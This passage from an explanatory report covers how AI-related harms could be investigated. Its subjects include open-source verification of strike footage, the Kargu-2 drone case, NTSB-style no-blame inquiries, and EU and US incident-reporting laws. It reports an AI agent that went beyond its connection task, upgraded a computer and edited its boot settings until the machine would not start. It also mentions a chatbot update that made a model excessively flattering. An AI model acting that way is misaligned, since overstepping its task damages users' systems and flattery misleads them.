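- the page's underlying HTML code, which contains more information than the visible page;
- an image of the full page, with the date and time.

Under the Protocol, investigators should ideally also save the original video or photograph, its metadata, any comments needed to understand it, and a record of who collected it, when, from which computer and under what assumed identity. They should compute a hash of the file when they collect it. One copy then stays untouched, while analysts work on duplicates and log every change. The Protocol repeats IT specialists' usual advice to keep at least three copies, on at least two types of storage, with one in a different place. Checking the hashes of a random sample of files from time to time shows whether any of them have decayed.

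To verify material, investigators examine the source (does the account's history suggest that its owner was in the country?), the file (has anyone altered it?) and the content, and then check whether all three are consistent. The Protocol also tells them to write down their search terms and starting assumptions, which is tedious but lets a defence lawyer find out what the investigators never looked for.

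Investigators often struggle most to identify who made a piece of digital evidence. The International Criminal Court's technical standard calls for the evidence's source, original author and chain of custody, according to The Engine Room's *Resources for Human Rights Documenters*. Many war videos come from anonymous accounts, and an earlier copy may have circulated in private messages. According to the Protocol, investigators can usually authenticate a video in other ways, for instance by establishing where it was filmed.

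A hash can't show that a file was genuine to begin with. The Protocol's cover picture is a fake satellite image that Ahmed Elgamal made with AI, and a hash would work just as well on it as on a real one. The chain of custody begins with the download, so investigators have to rely on verification for everything before that.

### How Airwars grades a claim

Airwars' basic unit is the incident, a particular time and place where at least one source alleges that a weapon killed or injured civilians. Its researchers search mainly in the local language, include sources of every political leaning, and then grade the claim. The table combines Airwars' general definitions with those in its *Methodology note* (2023) on Gaza.

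| Grade | What it takes |
|---|---|
| Confirmed | A party to the conflict has accepted responsibility for the harm |
| Fair | Two or more credible sources report the harm, and a particular party was probably or certainly active nearby |
| Weak | A single source, or too little support for the harm or for who caused it |
| Contested | Sources disagree about who was responsible |
| Discounted | Later information suggests that the claim was wrong, for example because the dead were fighters |

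Airwars labels the strike itself separately, as declared by a party, likely, contested or a single-source claim. It records casualties as a range. If a source reports five deaths and later reports ten, Airwars uses ten. It does not count people missing under rubble as dead until a source says they are, and if sources dispute whether the victims were civilians, it sets the minimum at zero.

Airwars publishes its rules, so anyone can see their weak points. It assumes that a victim was a civilian unless a source indicates otherwise, so it will sometimes count a fighter as a civilian. It also relaxed the requirement for a "fair" grade in Gaza, where one source that names a party is enough, because local sources take it for granted that Israeli forces are bombing them and rarely name them. This is sensible, but it makes a "fair" case in Gaza weaker evidence of who carried out the strike than a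 "fair" case elsewhere.

Airwars can establish the facts of a strike without the suspect's cooperation, but it gives its top grade, "confirmed", only when the suspect acknowledges responsibility. Even a strike with a hundred named victims and an identified missile can't be graded "confirmed" while the government responsible stays silent.

### Raqqa, 2017

The best-known test of these methods against an official count was in Raqqa, the Syrian city that a US-led coalition and its local allies took from Islamic State in 2017. Amnesty International and Airwars concluded that the coalition had killed at least 1,600 civilians there. The coalition had admitted 159 deaths by 24 April 2019, according to Airwars' *At least 1,600 civilians died in US-led Coalition actions at Raqqa* (2019). The Intercept's *Coalition Airstrikes in Raqqa Killed at Least 1,600 Civilians* (2019) called the higher figure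 the most methodical estimate to date.

How each side reached its number matters, because a tenfold gap does not show which was right. Amnesty International and Airwars built their database from thousands of social media posts and other material, while students and staff at six universities checked video of the battle. The two organizations had names for more than 1,000 of the dead, and Amnesty's researchers verified 641 of those in Raqqa. Even if every other case were wrong, 641 deaths would still be four times the coalition's figure. The roughly 600 unnamed people are the least certain part of the total.

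The coalition counted a death only if its own action had more likely than not caused it. That is the ordinary civil standard, but the coalition was judging its own conduct, and it counted a lack of information against the claim. In one *Monthly Civilian Casualty Report*, its command, CJTF-OIR, listed 46 allegations as "non-credible" because it had insufficient information, though this did not show they were false. In the same report it admitted a 2015 strike on Hawijah, in Iraq, but could not say how many civilians had died. Totals built from such assessments are likely to be too low. By the end of April 2019 the coalition had acknowledged 1,302 civilian deaths across Iraq and Syria since 2014, according to Amnesty International's *U.S.-led Coalition admission of 1300 civilian deaths in Iraq and Syria* (2019). The two groups had counted more than that for Raqqa alone.

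So the independent count was almost certainly much closer to the truth. But the strongest evidence for it came from people who walked around the city and talked to families, which they could do because the fighting was over and nobody stopped them. They used remote research to decide where to go. It is harder to say how accurate the count would have been without the visit.

### Fakes, blackouts and missing cases

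The fakes that followed the Minab strike were old-fashioned, even though anyone can fake a video. One was a real photograph of a missile launch that supposedly showed an Iranian rocket misfiring near the school, but it came from Zanjan, some 800 miles away, and had snow-capped mountains in the background. Another was a "confession" by the Iranian authorities that came from a pro-monarchy Telegram channel. Ordinary checking exposed both within two days.

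AI-generated footage is harder to catch than recycled footage, because a newly generated video has no earlier copy for a reverse image search to find. A careful forger could also copy the trees and kerbs from public satellite images so that the location matches. The best defence is to give little weight to any single clip and look for agreement between sources that would be hard to coordinate, such as videos from several phones at different angles, a satellite image, hospital records and the names of the dead. Faking all of these is possible but would take much more work.

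Fakes also give people an excuse to dismiss real evidence, which someone must then spend time verifying. When aerial pictures of the graves at Minab appeared, some accounts said they came from Pakistan. Democracy Now! reported that the BBC and The New York Times had verified the images.

Governments can also cut off the supply of images. On 6 March 2026 the US company Planet Labs, a major supplier to news organisations, began delaying new pictures of the Gulf states by 96 hours, and soon extended the delay to 14 days and a wider area. On 4 April it told customers that it would withhold images of Iran and the surrounding conflict zone indefinitely. Shakil (2026) reports in *Satellite firm Planet Labs to indefinitely withhold Iran war images* that the US government had asked all satellite imagery providers to do this. New Space Economy's *Satellite Imagery Blackout* (2026) lists Vantor, formerly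 Maxar, as another company that had tightened access or was considering it.

Planet's stated reason was that an enemy could use fresh images to attack allied forces. That worry is reasonable for pictures a few hours old but much weaker for pictures several weeks old. The restriction meant that a party to the war could limit evidence about its own strikes by making a request. The Antiwar.com article *US Satellite Firm Blacks Out Iran War Images Per US Government Request* notes that Planet allowed exceptions for urgent needs and for releases in the public interest. However, the company decides what is in the public interest.

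The hold had gaps. It went back only to 9 March, according to The Wire's *Trump Asks Satellite Imaging Firm Planet Labs to Indefinitely Withhold Visuals* (2026), so it left out the first nine days of the war. The European Union's Sentinel satellites also kept supplying images, including one of a burning port from 13 March that illustrates TheWrap's *Satellite Company Halts Distribution of Images That Help Press Cover Iran War* (2026). Sentinel's free images can show a large fire or a cargo plane on a runway, but they are far too coarse to show a mural on a school wall. Suspects can also avoid being seen by satellites without any government's help. The UN Panel found that crews in Libya stopped unloading weapons during the 90 minutes of daylight when commercial satellites passed over, or unloaded at night.

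An internet shutdown cuts investigators off from witnesses as well as videos. Iran had cut almost all connections when Tabrizy was working on Minab, so she could verify the footage that got out but could not reach families or bystanders. Much of this testimony emerges later. Airwars' entry on the school draws heavily on interviews that survivors and parents gave to Iranian media weeks afterwards. But the Iranian state could censor those media, and it had every reason to let people talk about this attack. Families of people killed by Iran's own forces might not have had the same opportunity to speak.

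The most serious of these weaknesses is selection. Investigators can locate a clip more easily if it shows something distinctive. In a study of Gaza footage, *The use of explosive weapons in videos and images*, researchers scored each clip from one to five on this, with blurry or generic scenes at the bottom. A blast beside a famous minaret is therefore more likely to enter the record than one in a field. The Berkeley Protocol also warns that a search for evidence of rape will tend to miss male and older victims. Airwars logs every allegation it finds, not just the dramatic ones, which is a good partial remedy, but it can't log what nobody reported. The Loop's *Why civilian harm is difficult to measure in short urban air campaigns* makes the same point about the 2025 conflict between Israel and Iran, when limited access and political sensitivity left gaps in every recording system.

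Selection may not matter much when investigating a single incident, but it matters a great deal when estimating how often AI-assisted strikes go wrong, because the visible cases aren't a fair sample. Some forms of AI misuse, such as a chatbot giving advice to a poisoner, also leave nothing for a bystander to film.

### The drone in Libya

Even good footage of an attack may not show what part AI played in it. The UN Panel that tracked the *Ana* had this problem with the Kargu-2, a small Turkish quadcopter, made by STM, that dives at its target and explodes. An operator can fly it by hand, or it can steer itself using machine vision. In 2020 Turkey was arming Libya's UN-backed government against the forces of Khalifa Haftar, a commander who had tried to take Tripoli.

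In its 2021 report, the Panel wrote that larger drones "or the lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2" had hunted down Haftar's retreating troops and convoys. It added that the autonomous weapons "were programmed to attack targets without requiring data connectivity" with an operator. Within months, news outlets around the world ran headlines suggesting that a robot had hunted people on its own for the first time.

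The Panel had claimed less than that. The "or" in its wording leaves open which weapon hit whom, and the passage gives no date or place for an autonomous attack and identifies no victim. The Lieber Institute's *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* (2021) pointed out that the Panel did not say for certain that such a system had killed anyone. An article from The Verge, reprinted in Rešlová's *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, warned against over-reading the report but itself misread "significant casualties" as referring to Haftar's troops rather than air-defence systems.

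The Panel's evidence for the claim was thin. A footnote to the whole passage on the fighting lists confidential military sources, reporting by the UN mission in Libya, two think-tank publications, the Panel's own analysis and social media commentary. None of these is tied to the sentence about autonomy. An annex on the Kargu-2 consists of an infographic. The Panel's table of embargo violations dates its identification of the drone to 27 May 2020 and calls it a "loitering munition", an older and broader term for weapons that circle an area before striking. This evidence reasonably supports the finding that Turkey had supplied Kargu-2s, which the Panel had a mandate to investigate. The remark about how the drones chose their targets became the most famous line in the 548-page report, but it was incidental to that finding.

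Better pictures would not have shown whether a human was flying the drone. A bystander's video might show it dive and explode, but the analyst Zachary Kallenborn told The Verge that a Kargu-2 looks exactly the same either way. *Libya's UAV Strike Should Galvanize Efforts to Do Something About Autonomous Weapons*, from the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, notes that a witness on the ground cannot tell whether there is a radio link. Howitzers and rocket launchers were also firing in the same offensive, so it would have been difficult even to say which weapon had caused a particular death.

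Wreckage is more informative, but mainly about the type of weapon. The Panel used images of wreckage to identify another Turkish drone, the Anka, with more than 80 per cent confidence. A camera and a processor among the fragments of a Kargu-2 would show that it could have tracked a target by itself, but not that it did so on that flight, because the same hardware serves both modes. A memory chip might show which mode was used if it survived, but it would have been next to an explosive charge. UNIDIR cautions that even examining a weapon's insides won't always reveal what it can do.

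The manufacturer was no more help. STM had advertised the Kargu-2's machine-learning algorithms as effective against moving targets, including people. After the report came out, STM's chief executive, Ozgur Guleryuz, said that an operator has to press a button to attack, according to The EurAsian Times. A Turkish defence official, Ismail Demir, also denied autonomous attacks, and TurDef's *Demir Denies UN Report* pointed out that the allegation came from unnamed people. That's a fair criticism of the Panel, but STM had a motive to exaggerate the drone's abilities when selling it and to play them down when the UN was asking about it.

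The two accounts may not conflict. An operator could press a button to approve a target on a screen, and the drone could then follow it without a radio link. UNIDIR compares this with a heat-seeking missile, which few people would call a killer robot. Or the operator could press a button to launch the drone at an area and let the software choose whom to attack. An investigator would do better to drop the word "autonomous" and ask who or what selected the target, when, and whether anyone could still have called off the attack.

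The answers would have been in the instructions loaded before the flight, the control station's records and the operator's memory. The Libyan government's forces and their Turkish advisers probably had these. The Panel had already asked Turkey about its arms shipments to Libya and received no detailed reply.

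## Safety boards that investigate without assigning blame

One of the first things air accident investigators collect is the kind of record that the UN Panel lacked in Libya. Airliners must carry recorders built to survive a crash, and investigators have a legal right to the data on them. In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates these accidents and leaves punishment and compensation to others.

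A road investigation by the US National Transportation Safety Board shows what a similar board could do for AI. On 17 April 2021, a Tesla hit a tree in Spring, Texas, and burned, killing both men inside. A local police official said his investigators were certain that nobody had been in the driver's seat, and many people blamed Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance software. The fire had destroyed the car's main data store, but the board's staff recovered readings from a damaged crash recorder, which showed that someone in the driver's seat had pressed the accelerator almost to the floor. A home security camera had filmed the owner getting in behind the wheel. Investigators also took a similar car to the same road and found that Autopilot's steering function would not switch on there. The board concluded that the owner had been speeding while impaired by alcohol and sedating antihistamines.

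A prosecutor might never have tested the road, since there was nobody left to charge, and Tesla would have struggled to convince the public by clearing itself. The board could test the road and be believed because it had technical staff and access to the wreck, and wasn't trying to win a case.

This approach suits AI for other reasons too. Airlines fly hundreds of aircraft of the same design, so when investigators find a fault in one wreck, engineers can fix it in the rest. Similarly, millions of people may use the same AI model, so fixing a fault found in one incident could protect many others. Many AI failures also have no obvious culprit. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made its GPT-4o model excessively flattering, and even the company found the cause hard to identify. Ezell and colleagues quote its explanation that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial, may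 have caused the problem in combination. Accident investigators regularly deal with such combinations, which give prosecutors little to work with.

The treaty on civil aviation also sets rules for investigating across borders. The country where an aircraft crashes normally leads the inquiry, and the countries that designed, built, registered and operated the aircraft may send representatives. If AI had the same rules, a country where a foreign chatbot contributed to deaths could lead its own inquiry, and the developer's home country could send officials and the developer's engineers to help.

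### How the NTSB works

The NTSB investigates every civil aviation accident in the United States, according to its *Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request* (2026), so it doesn't need evidence of wrongdoing to begin. It can choose which road crashes to investigate, and takes only a few. At the end of September 2025 it had 416 employees to handle more than 1,300 new domestic cases and about 450 foreign ones a year.

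Congress created the board in 1967 as part of the Department of Transportation, then separated it from the department in 1974. The department includes the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which writes safety rules and certifies aircraft, and investigators often have to ask whether the FAA missed something. The board is better protected from the FAA than from the White House. The president nominates its five members and the Senate confirms them. President Trump dismissed one member, Alvin Brown, in 2025.

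The investigation of Alaska Airlines flight 1282 shows the procedure. On 5 January 2024, a panel blew out of the side of the Boeing 737 MAX 9 soon after it left Portland, Oregon. Nobody died. After an accident, an airline must preserve the wreckage and recordings until the board takes custody of them. The board can remove parts for testing and issue subpoenas, which are demands for evidence that a court can enforce. The panel was recovered, and the lack of damage around its bolt holes showed that four bolts had been missing before it came loose. But the cockpit voice recorder kept only two hours of sound and recorded over the accident before anyone switched it off.

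The board invites companies whose products or staff were involved to join the inquiry as "parties", alongside the FAA, which always takes part. The companies supply engineers who know the equipment. A party can't send lawyers or insurers as its representatives or release information without permission. It can propose findings, but the board writes the analysis alone. Boeing was a party to the Alaska inquiry. In June 2024, after a Boeing executive gave journalists unpublished details, the board cut off the company's access to investigative information, though Boeing formally remained a party.

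An AI board would need something like the party system used by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), because few outsiders can interpret a developer's logs. But that system gives a company facing lawsuits an early look at the evidence, which victims' families do not get. In a 2000 study for the NTSB, the research organisation RAND warned that the threat of litigation gave parties a conflict of interest.

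At the end of an investigation, the board publishes a "probable cause". In the Alaska case, this was Boeing's failure to give its factory workers adequate training, guidance and oversight. US law bars anyone from using the board's report, including the probable cause, in a civil suit for damages, but courts generally admit its investigators' earlier factual reports.

The NTSB can't make anyone act on its conclusions. It had issued 15,682 safety recommendations by September 2025, but it has no power to regulate or start enforcement action. The FAA, not the NTSB, grounded similar aircraft the day after the Alaska accident.

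The board also gives up the lead to the FBI if the Attorney General, after consulting the board's chair, decides that the circumstances reasonably indicate a crash may have been an intentional crime. The board may still continue its own investigation.

### The case for leaving blame out

The argument for this kind of inquiry has three premises:

1. People who made or saw a mistake will talk more freely to an investigator who isn't trying to punish them.
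2. What they say helps the investigator find causes that would otherwise stay hidden.
3. Once people know the causes, they can remove them, and fewer accidents follow.

There is good evidence that people talk more freely when they are protected from blame. Since 1976 NASA has run a confidential reporting system for pilots, controllers and other aviation workers, which has received more than two million reports. The FAA generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the person reports it promptly. Some of those people would have come forward anyway, but probably not enough to produce two million reports. During the Alaska inquiry the board's chair, Jennifer Homendy, told senators that seeking the names of individual Boeing workers could discourage others from talking. But the protection is weaker than "no blame" suggests. The board can't promise immunity, and it often publishes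 interviews, which a prosecutor may read.

The second premise holds for some causes but not others. The driver in the Spring crash was dead, but the board found the cause from a recorder and a camera, without needing anyone to confess. Testimony is most useful for explaining why an organisation let a mistake happen. A log can show that a developer released a model without a particular safety test, but probably not that a manager had cancelled the test to meet a deadline.

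The safety record supports the third premise. Between February 2009 and January 2025, no crash of a US airliner killed more than one person. Better engines, training and regulation all contributed, so it is hard to say how much the board did. AI developers could act on a finding faster than airlines can, since they can change a model for all its users at once. But they replace models within months, and a finding about a withdrawn model may not apply to the next one.

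### When somebody meant to do it

The argument for investigating without blame is weaker when the misuse is deliberate. A promise of no blame won't persuade someone who used a chatbot to plan a poisoning to explain what he did, and few people would want to make him that promise. NASA's system excludes crimes for this reason. Publishing findings is also riskier. A report on a faulty bolt helps every airline and harms nobody, but a detailed report on how someone got round a model's safeguards would help others do the same. An AI board would therefore have to keep some findings confidential, and the public would have to take more on trust.

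A safety board can learn useful things even from a deliberate act. In March 2015 the co-pilot of Germanwings flight 9525 locked the captain out of the cockpit and flew into a mountain in the French Alps, killing all 150 people on board. The French air accident investigators concluded that he had crashed the plane deliberately. They also found that several doctors had treated him for mental illness without telling the airline or the authorities, and that fear of losing his income may have kept him from reporting it himself. They recommended clearer rules on when doctors should break confidentiality, and ways to reduce the financial risk for pilots who admit they are ill. There could be no murder trial because the co-pilot was dead, and a court would have had little reason to examine these issues anyway.

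The same division of work would suit the hypothetical poisoning at the water plant. Police would deal with the former employee, and a safety board would ask why his old password still worked, whether the chatbot's safeguards had failed and whether anyone at the company had noticed his conversations. The people who could answer those questions have something to be embarrassed about, and a no-blame inquiry is designed for such witnesses.

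Whether an incident was deliberate is the last of the six questions, but investigators need a provisional answer near the start to decide whether to hand the case to the FBI. After EgyptAir flight 990 crashed into the Atlantic in 1999, killing 217 people, US officials considered a handover, but Egypt objected and the safety board kept the case. In 2002 the board concluded that the relief first officer's movements of the controls had caused the crash, but it did not determine why he made them. Egypt's investigators blamed a mechanical fault. The board's decision to leave the question of intent open was defensible on the evidence but satisfied neither government.

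### Tesla, Ford and the driver's hands

The board's work on driver-assistance software is the closest existing practice to an AI accident inquiry. This software steers, brakes and accelerates, but the driver has to keep watching the road.

In May 2016 a Tesla on Autopilot drove under a lorry that was crossing a highway near Williston, Florida, killing the car's driver. The car's data showed that Autopilot had been on for 37 minutes and had detected the driver's hands on the wheel for only 25 seconds of that time. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the lorry driver had failed to give way and that the car driver had relied too heavily on the automation, which Tesla's design had allowed. The data were in Tesla's own format, so investigators needed the company to translate them. The board asked the government to require manufacturers to record such data in a standard format,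 because otherwise investigators have to trust the manufacturer's interpretation.

Tesla was also a party to the inquiry into a crash in Mountain View, California, in March 2018, until the board removed it for publishing information about the case that pointed to the driver's inattention. The board's investigators still had the car's data. Autopilot had steered the car out of its lane towards a concrete barrier and accelerated, and the car hit the barrier at about 71 miles an hour. Records from the driver's phone indicated that he had probably been playing a game. A crash cushion in front of the barrier might have saved him, but another car had crushed it 11 days earlier and the state had not repaired it.

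The board's conclusion covered the software, the driver, Tesla's weak monitoring of drivers and the unrepaired cushion. An investigator can list several contributors this way without deciding whether any one of them was enough on its own, the question that makes the legal test of causation difficult to apply. But such a list doesn't show how much each one mattered, so Tesla and the driver's family could both find support in it.

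Ford's BlueCruise lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on approved highways while a camera checks that they are looking ahead. In February and March 2024, cars using it hit stationary vehicles at night in San Antonio and Philadelphia, killing three people. The NTSB opened investigations of both crashes and established within months that the software had been on. The highway regulator, which runs its own inquiries, reported that above 62 miles an hour BlueCruise was designed to ignore stationary objects its sensors detected, to avoid braking for false alarms. If so, the software worked as intended, and an investigator looking only for a malfunction would have missed the problem. Pennsylvania police separately charged the Philadelphia driver with homicide while driving under the influence, so a safety inquiry and a prosecution can proceed at the same time.

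These cases also show that the board can do little when a company ignores it. In 2017 it asked six carmakers to stop drivers from using such systems on roads the systems were not designed for. By February 2020, all but Tesla had replied. In December 2023, Tesla recalled about two million cars to strengthen its checks on drivers, after an investigation by the highway regulator, which can order a recall.

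### Finding the causes of an agent's mistake

An AI agent, a system that carries out tasks on its own with tools such as a web browser, can fail in more ways than a lane-keeping program. Air accident investigators sort the causes of human mistakes into four levels: the organisation's habits, its supervisors' decisions, the conditions the person was working in and the unsafe act itself. Ezell and colleagues adapt this scheme to AI agents and divide the causes of failure into three groups. System factors come from how developers built the agent, including its training, its system prompt and its "scaffolding", the code that connects the model to its tools. Contextual factors come from the task, the tools and the information available. Cognitive errors are failures in what the agent notices, understands, decides or does, and system and contextual factors make them more likely.

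In one of their examples, from 2024, Buck Shlegeris, who runs an AI safety organisation, asked an agent he had built on Anthropic's Claude to connect to another computer on his network, then walked away. The agent found the computer and connected, then upgraded its software and eventually edited the settings that control how it starts. Shlegeris had come back by then and was amused enough to let the agent continue, and the computer would no longer start.

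| Possible cause | What happened | Evidence that would test it |
|---|---|---|
| System: scaffolding | The program let the agent continue after it had connected | The program's code |
| System: training | The model may have learned to keep working after finishing a task | Training records, or repeated tests of the same model version |
| Context: task | The request did not say what to do after connecting | The user's exact words |
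| Context: tools | The agent could run commands that changed essential settings | Permissions on both computers |
| Cognitive error | The agent treated upgrades as part of the job, then got the settings wrong | The log of its commands, their results and its written reasoning |

Most of these explanations can be true together, and each suggests a different fix. Shlegeris could have added a stopping rule or restricted the agent's permissions, while only Anthropic could have changed the training. An investigator could also rerun the task, changing one thing each time. If the agent stopped after connecting whenever the request ended with "then stop", the vague instruction would seem to have contributed. If it upgraded the computer anyway, the model would seem the more likely cause. Agents don't behave identically on every run, so the investigator would need many repetitions, as well as the model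 version Shlegeris used.

He had the log because he was running the agent himself. Victims of a commercial agent usually wouldn't have a log, so an investigator would depend on the company's records.

Their scheme is less useful for investigating deliberate misuse. It defines a cognitive error as a failure to perform the intended task, so an agent that skilfully does what a criminal intended has not made one. An investigator could instead point to training that made the model too obliging, or treat the criminal's request as part of the context. These findings may be correct and would help prevent a repetition, but they would not identify the criminal.

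### Designs for an AI board

In 2016 the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman proposed a National Algorithms Safety Board, whose tasks would include analysing disasters after they happened. A year later the roboticist Alan Winfield and the social scientist Marina Jirotka argued that robots should carry an "ethical black box", modelled on the flight recorder, to log what a robot sensed and decided. A board needs such recorders because other logs may be deleted before it arrives, and a recorder is of limited use unless someone independent has the right to read it.

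The nearest precedent outside transport was the US Cyber Safety Review Board, which studied major hacks but had no power to compel evidence. The government disbanded it in January 2025.

A civilian board of this kind would probably not have investigated the Minab strike. The NTSB's aviation mandate covers civil accidents and certain government flights, though it is leading the inquiry into the January 2025 collision between an Army helicopter and an airliner over Washington. US armed forces investigate their own crashes, and the Air Force has long run two inquiries after a serious one. The first aims to prevent a repeat, and witnesses can speak under a promise of confidentiality. The second produces a public report and gathers evidence for any legal action. A military can therefore accept no-blame investigation in principle, but in this case it is still investigating itself.

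In September 2026, Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, sought the Senate's unanimous consent for his Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act of 2026, which would create an AI Safety Board. One objection was enough to stop it, and Ted Cruz, a Republican, objected. Warner has said he will keep pushing the bill (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*).

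Despite its name, the proposed board looks more like a regulator than an accident investigator. Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026) describes a body within the Commerce Department that would set enforceable standards and get access to new models at least 45 days before release. Developers would have to report safety or security incidents within 30 days, or within 72 hours if there was an imminent threat to national security. Neither that article nor Grube's *Schatz Pushes AI Oversight As Tech Goes Rogue* (2026) mentions a power to investigate an incident after a developer reports it. The bill may still include one, since news reports can leave out provisions. In an interview with Grube, the bill's co-sponsor Brian Schatz mainly presented it as a way to prevent a catastrophe.

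A bill that Warner had introduced in July supports the same conclusion. The *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026) would have an Artificial Intelligence Risk Board develop technical evaluations and best practices, but the board's listed duties do not include investigating incidents. Companies and researchers could voluntarily report incidents to the government's standards institute. The bill defines a safety incident as an event that "materially increases the risk" of danger to life, health, property or the environment, so near misses would count. It would also give a centre at the National Security Agency access to each powerful model's weights and configuration files at least 21 days before release. If the centre kept copies, investigators could check versions against them.

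Few people in Washington seem to be asking for a board to investigate AI accidents. In a September letter to the Senate, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other campaign groups cited "this summer's wave of multi-agent AI incidents" and called for binding standards and mandatory independent audits. These measures might well prevent more harm than an accident board would, but an audit before release can't show what a model contributed to a particular death.

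Congress could add investigations to the Safety Board's duties, but the board would then have to examine incidents involving models it had reviewed and companies that had followed its standards. It would have an interest in finding that neither its review nor its standards were at fault. Cruz complained that the bill gave the board and the Commerce Department too much authority, and said he would prefer a role for "independent judges". A separate investigator with no power to write rules or approve models would meet part of that objection, and would follow the arrangement Congress chose for aviation in 1974.

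## Regulators, police and courts with powers of compulsion

The NTSB can subpoena a company's records, but it can't punish the company for what they show. Regulators, police and courts can often do both. Between them they can order a developer to hand over its logs, search its offices, question its staff under oath and penalise anyone who refuses or lies. These powers are very important in AI cases because the party that holds the evidence often has the most to lose from disclosing it.

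A lawsuit over a fatal crash in Florida shows what powers of compulsion can achieve. In April 2019 a Tesla on Autopilot drove through a junction in Key Largo and hit a parked car, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, who was standing beside it. Tesla said for years that it could not find the car's recording of the crash. During the lawsuit her family's lawyers gained access to the car's computer, and their expert recovered the recording from a memory chip. The recovered data showed that the car had sent a copy to Tesla's servers within minutes of the crash. Tesla then located its own copy and denied having hidden it. In August 2025 a jury put a third of the blame on Tesla and ordered it to pay about $243 million. An investigator who relied on Tesla's voluntary cooperation would have had to accept its claim that it could not find the recording.

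Courts can also compel evidence on a large scale. In a copyright case brought by The New York Times and other publishers, a judge ordered OpenAI to hand over 20 million anonymised ChatGPT conversations. OpenAI objected that this would invade its users' privacy, but a second judge upheld the order in January 2026. Police can search a company's offices unannounced, while a written request for documents gives the company time to delete some. In February 2026, French police searched the Paris offices of X, the social network that hosts the chatbot Grok, in a criminal investigation that covered Holocaust denial and sexual deepfakes produced by Grok.

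A court also gives the accused a chance to test the evidence. Tesla could cross-examine the family's expert and call its own, whereas nobody could cross-examine the anonymous specialists who worked on Kafr Zeita. A court can also act on its findings by awarding compensation or sending someone to prison.

### Reporting in the European Union

Regulators can use their powers only if they know about an incident, so recent AI laws impose a duty to report. Under Article 73 of the EU's AI Act, the provider of a high-risk AI system, usually its developer, must report a serious incident to the market surveillance authority in the country where it occurred. This authority is the national regulator for product safety. A system is high-risk if it is a safety component of certain regulated products, such as lifts, or if it performs a sensitive task listed in the Act, such as sorting job applications or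 controlling a water supply. An organisation that only uses the system must immediately tell the provider about a serious incident, and then the authority.

The provider must report as soon as it establishes that its system caused the incident or is reasonably likely to have caused it. Sidhu and colleagues give the deadlines as 2 days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, 10 days for a death and 15 days for other serious incidents. These periods run from when the provider becomes aware of the incident, and the first report may be incomplete. But the provider itself judges whether its system was a likely cause, and a provider that would rather not know can interpret "likely" narrowly.

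After reporting an incident, the provider must investigate it. The provider must inform the authority before altering the system in a way that could affect later findings about the cause. The authority has seven days to take appropriate measures, which can include having a dangerous product withdrawn. It can demand documents and training data, inspect premises without warning and, if the documents and tests are insufficient, require the source code. A company that gives the authority misleading information risks a fine of up to €7.5 million or 1 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

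Most of Article 73 has little practical effect yet because it depends on the EU's rules for high-risk systems, which determine which systems are high-risk. In 2026 the EU postponed those rules to 2 December 2027 for systems on the list of sensitive uses and to 2 August 2028 for systems built into regulated products.

Different rules already apply to general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots. Since August 2025, developers of the most powerful models have had to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office "without undue delay". A voluntary code of practice, whose signatories include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, sets deadlines close to those in Article 73 and adds a 5-day deadline for serious cybersecurity breaches.

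The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. The AI Office can demand information from a developer, and can test the model or appoint independent experts to do so. The Commission can order the developer to restrict or withdraw the model, and can fine the developer up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. When one company makes both the model and the product built on it, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT, the AI Office also has the powers of a market surveillance authority over the product.

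In December 2026, a developer would probably have to report to the AI Office if its powerful chatbot helped someone poison a town's water. Oddly, the provider of faulty AI software that poisoned the town by itself while running at the waterworks would not yet have to report this under Article 73, though other laws might require someone to.

### Reporting in California and New York

Under California's SB 53, which has applied since January 2026, developers of frontier models (the most powerful general-purpose ones) must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, will generally require reports within 72 hours to a new office in the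 state's financial regulator.

California exempts developers' incident reports from its public records law and will publish only an anonymised summary each year, starting in 2027. Confidentiality protects trade secrets and details of weaknesses that others could exploit, and it probably makes developers more willing to report. But someone harmed in an incident might never learn that the developer reported it to the state.

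*The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws* (LaRoche, 2026), a lawyer's analysis of the laws in California, New York and Illinois, mainly criticizes them for requiring developers to report incidents without specifying what investigation should follow. California's SB 53 gives the Office of Emergency Services no power of its own to demand a developer's logs. The state's attorney general can sue a developer that fails to report and could obtain records through the lawsuit, but the case would be about the missing report. If a developer reports on time that its model may have contributed to a death, it has complied with this part of the law, which doesn't require anyone to check whether the report is correct.

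### What three federal bills would add

Three proposals in Congress, none of them yet law, would give federal officials more power to follow up on a report. Three Republicans and three Democrats introduced the FRONTIER Act in the House of Representatives on 23 July 2026 (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026). One of them, Lori Trahan, has since revised it (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, *The strongest AI bills yet*, 2026). The AI Incident Reporting Act dates from 25 June (PYMNTS, *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity*, 2026). The SAFE AI Act is still a discussion draft, which its sponsors published on 2 December (Targeted News Service).

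| Bill | Main route to evidence after an incident | What officials could do |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, as introduced in July | A licensed private assessor with access to records, staff and systems | Seek fines of up to $1 million a day; suspend a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk |
| AI Incident Reporting Act | Subpoenas from the Commerce Department | Impose fines of up to $2 million a day for breaches of the reporting duty |
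| SAFE AI Act, draft | Government evaluators inside AI companies | Impose civil penalties; stop a model that poses a serious and immediate danger |

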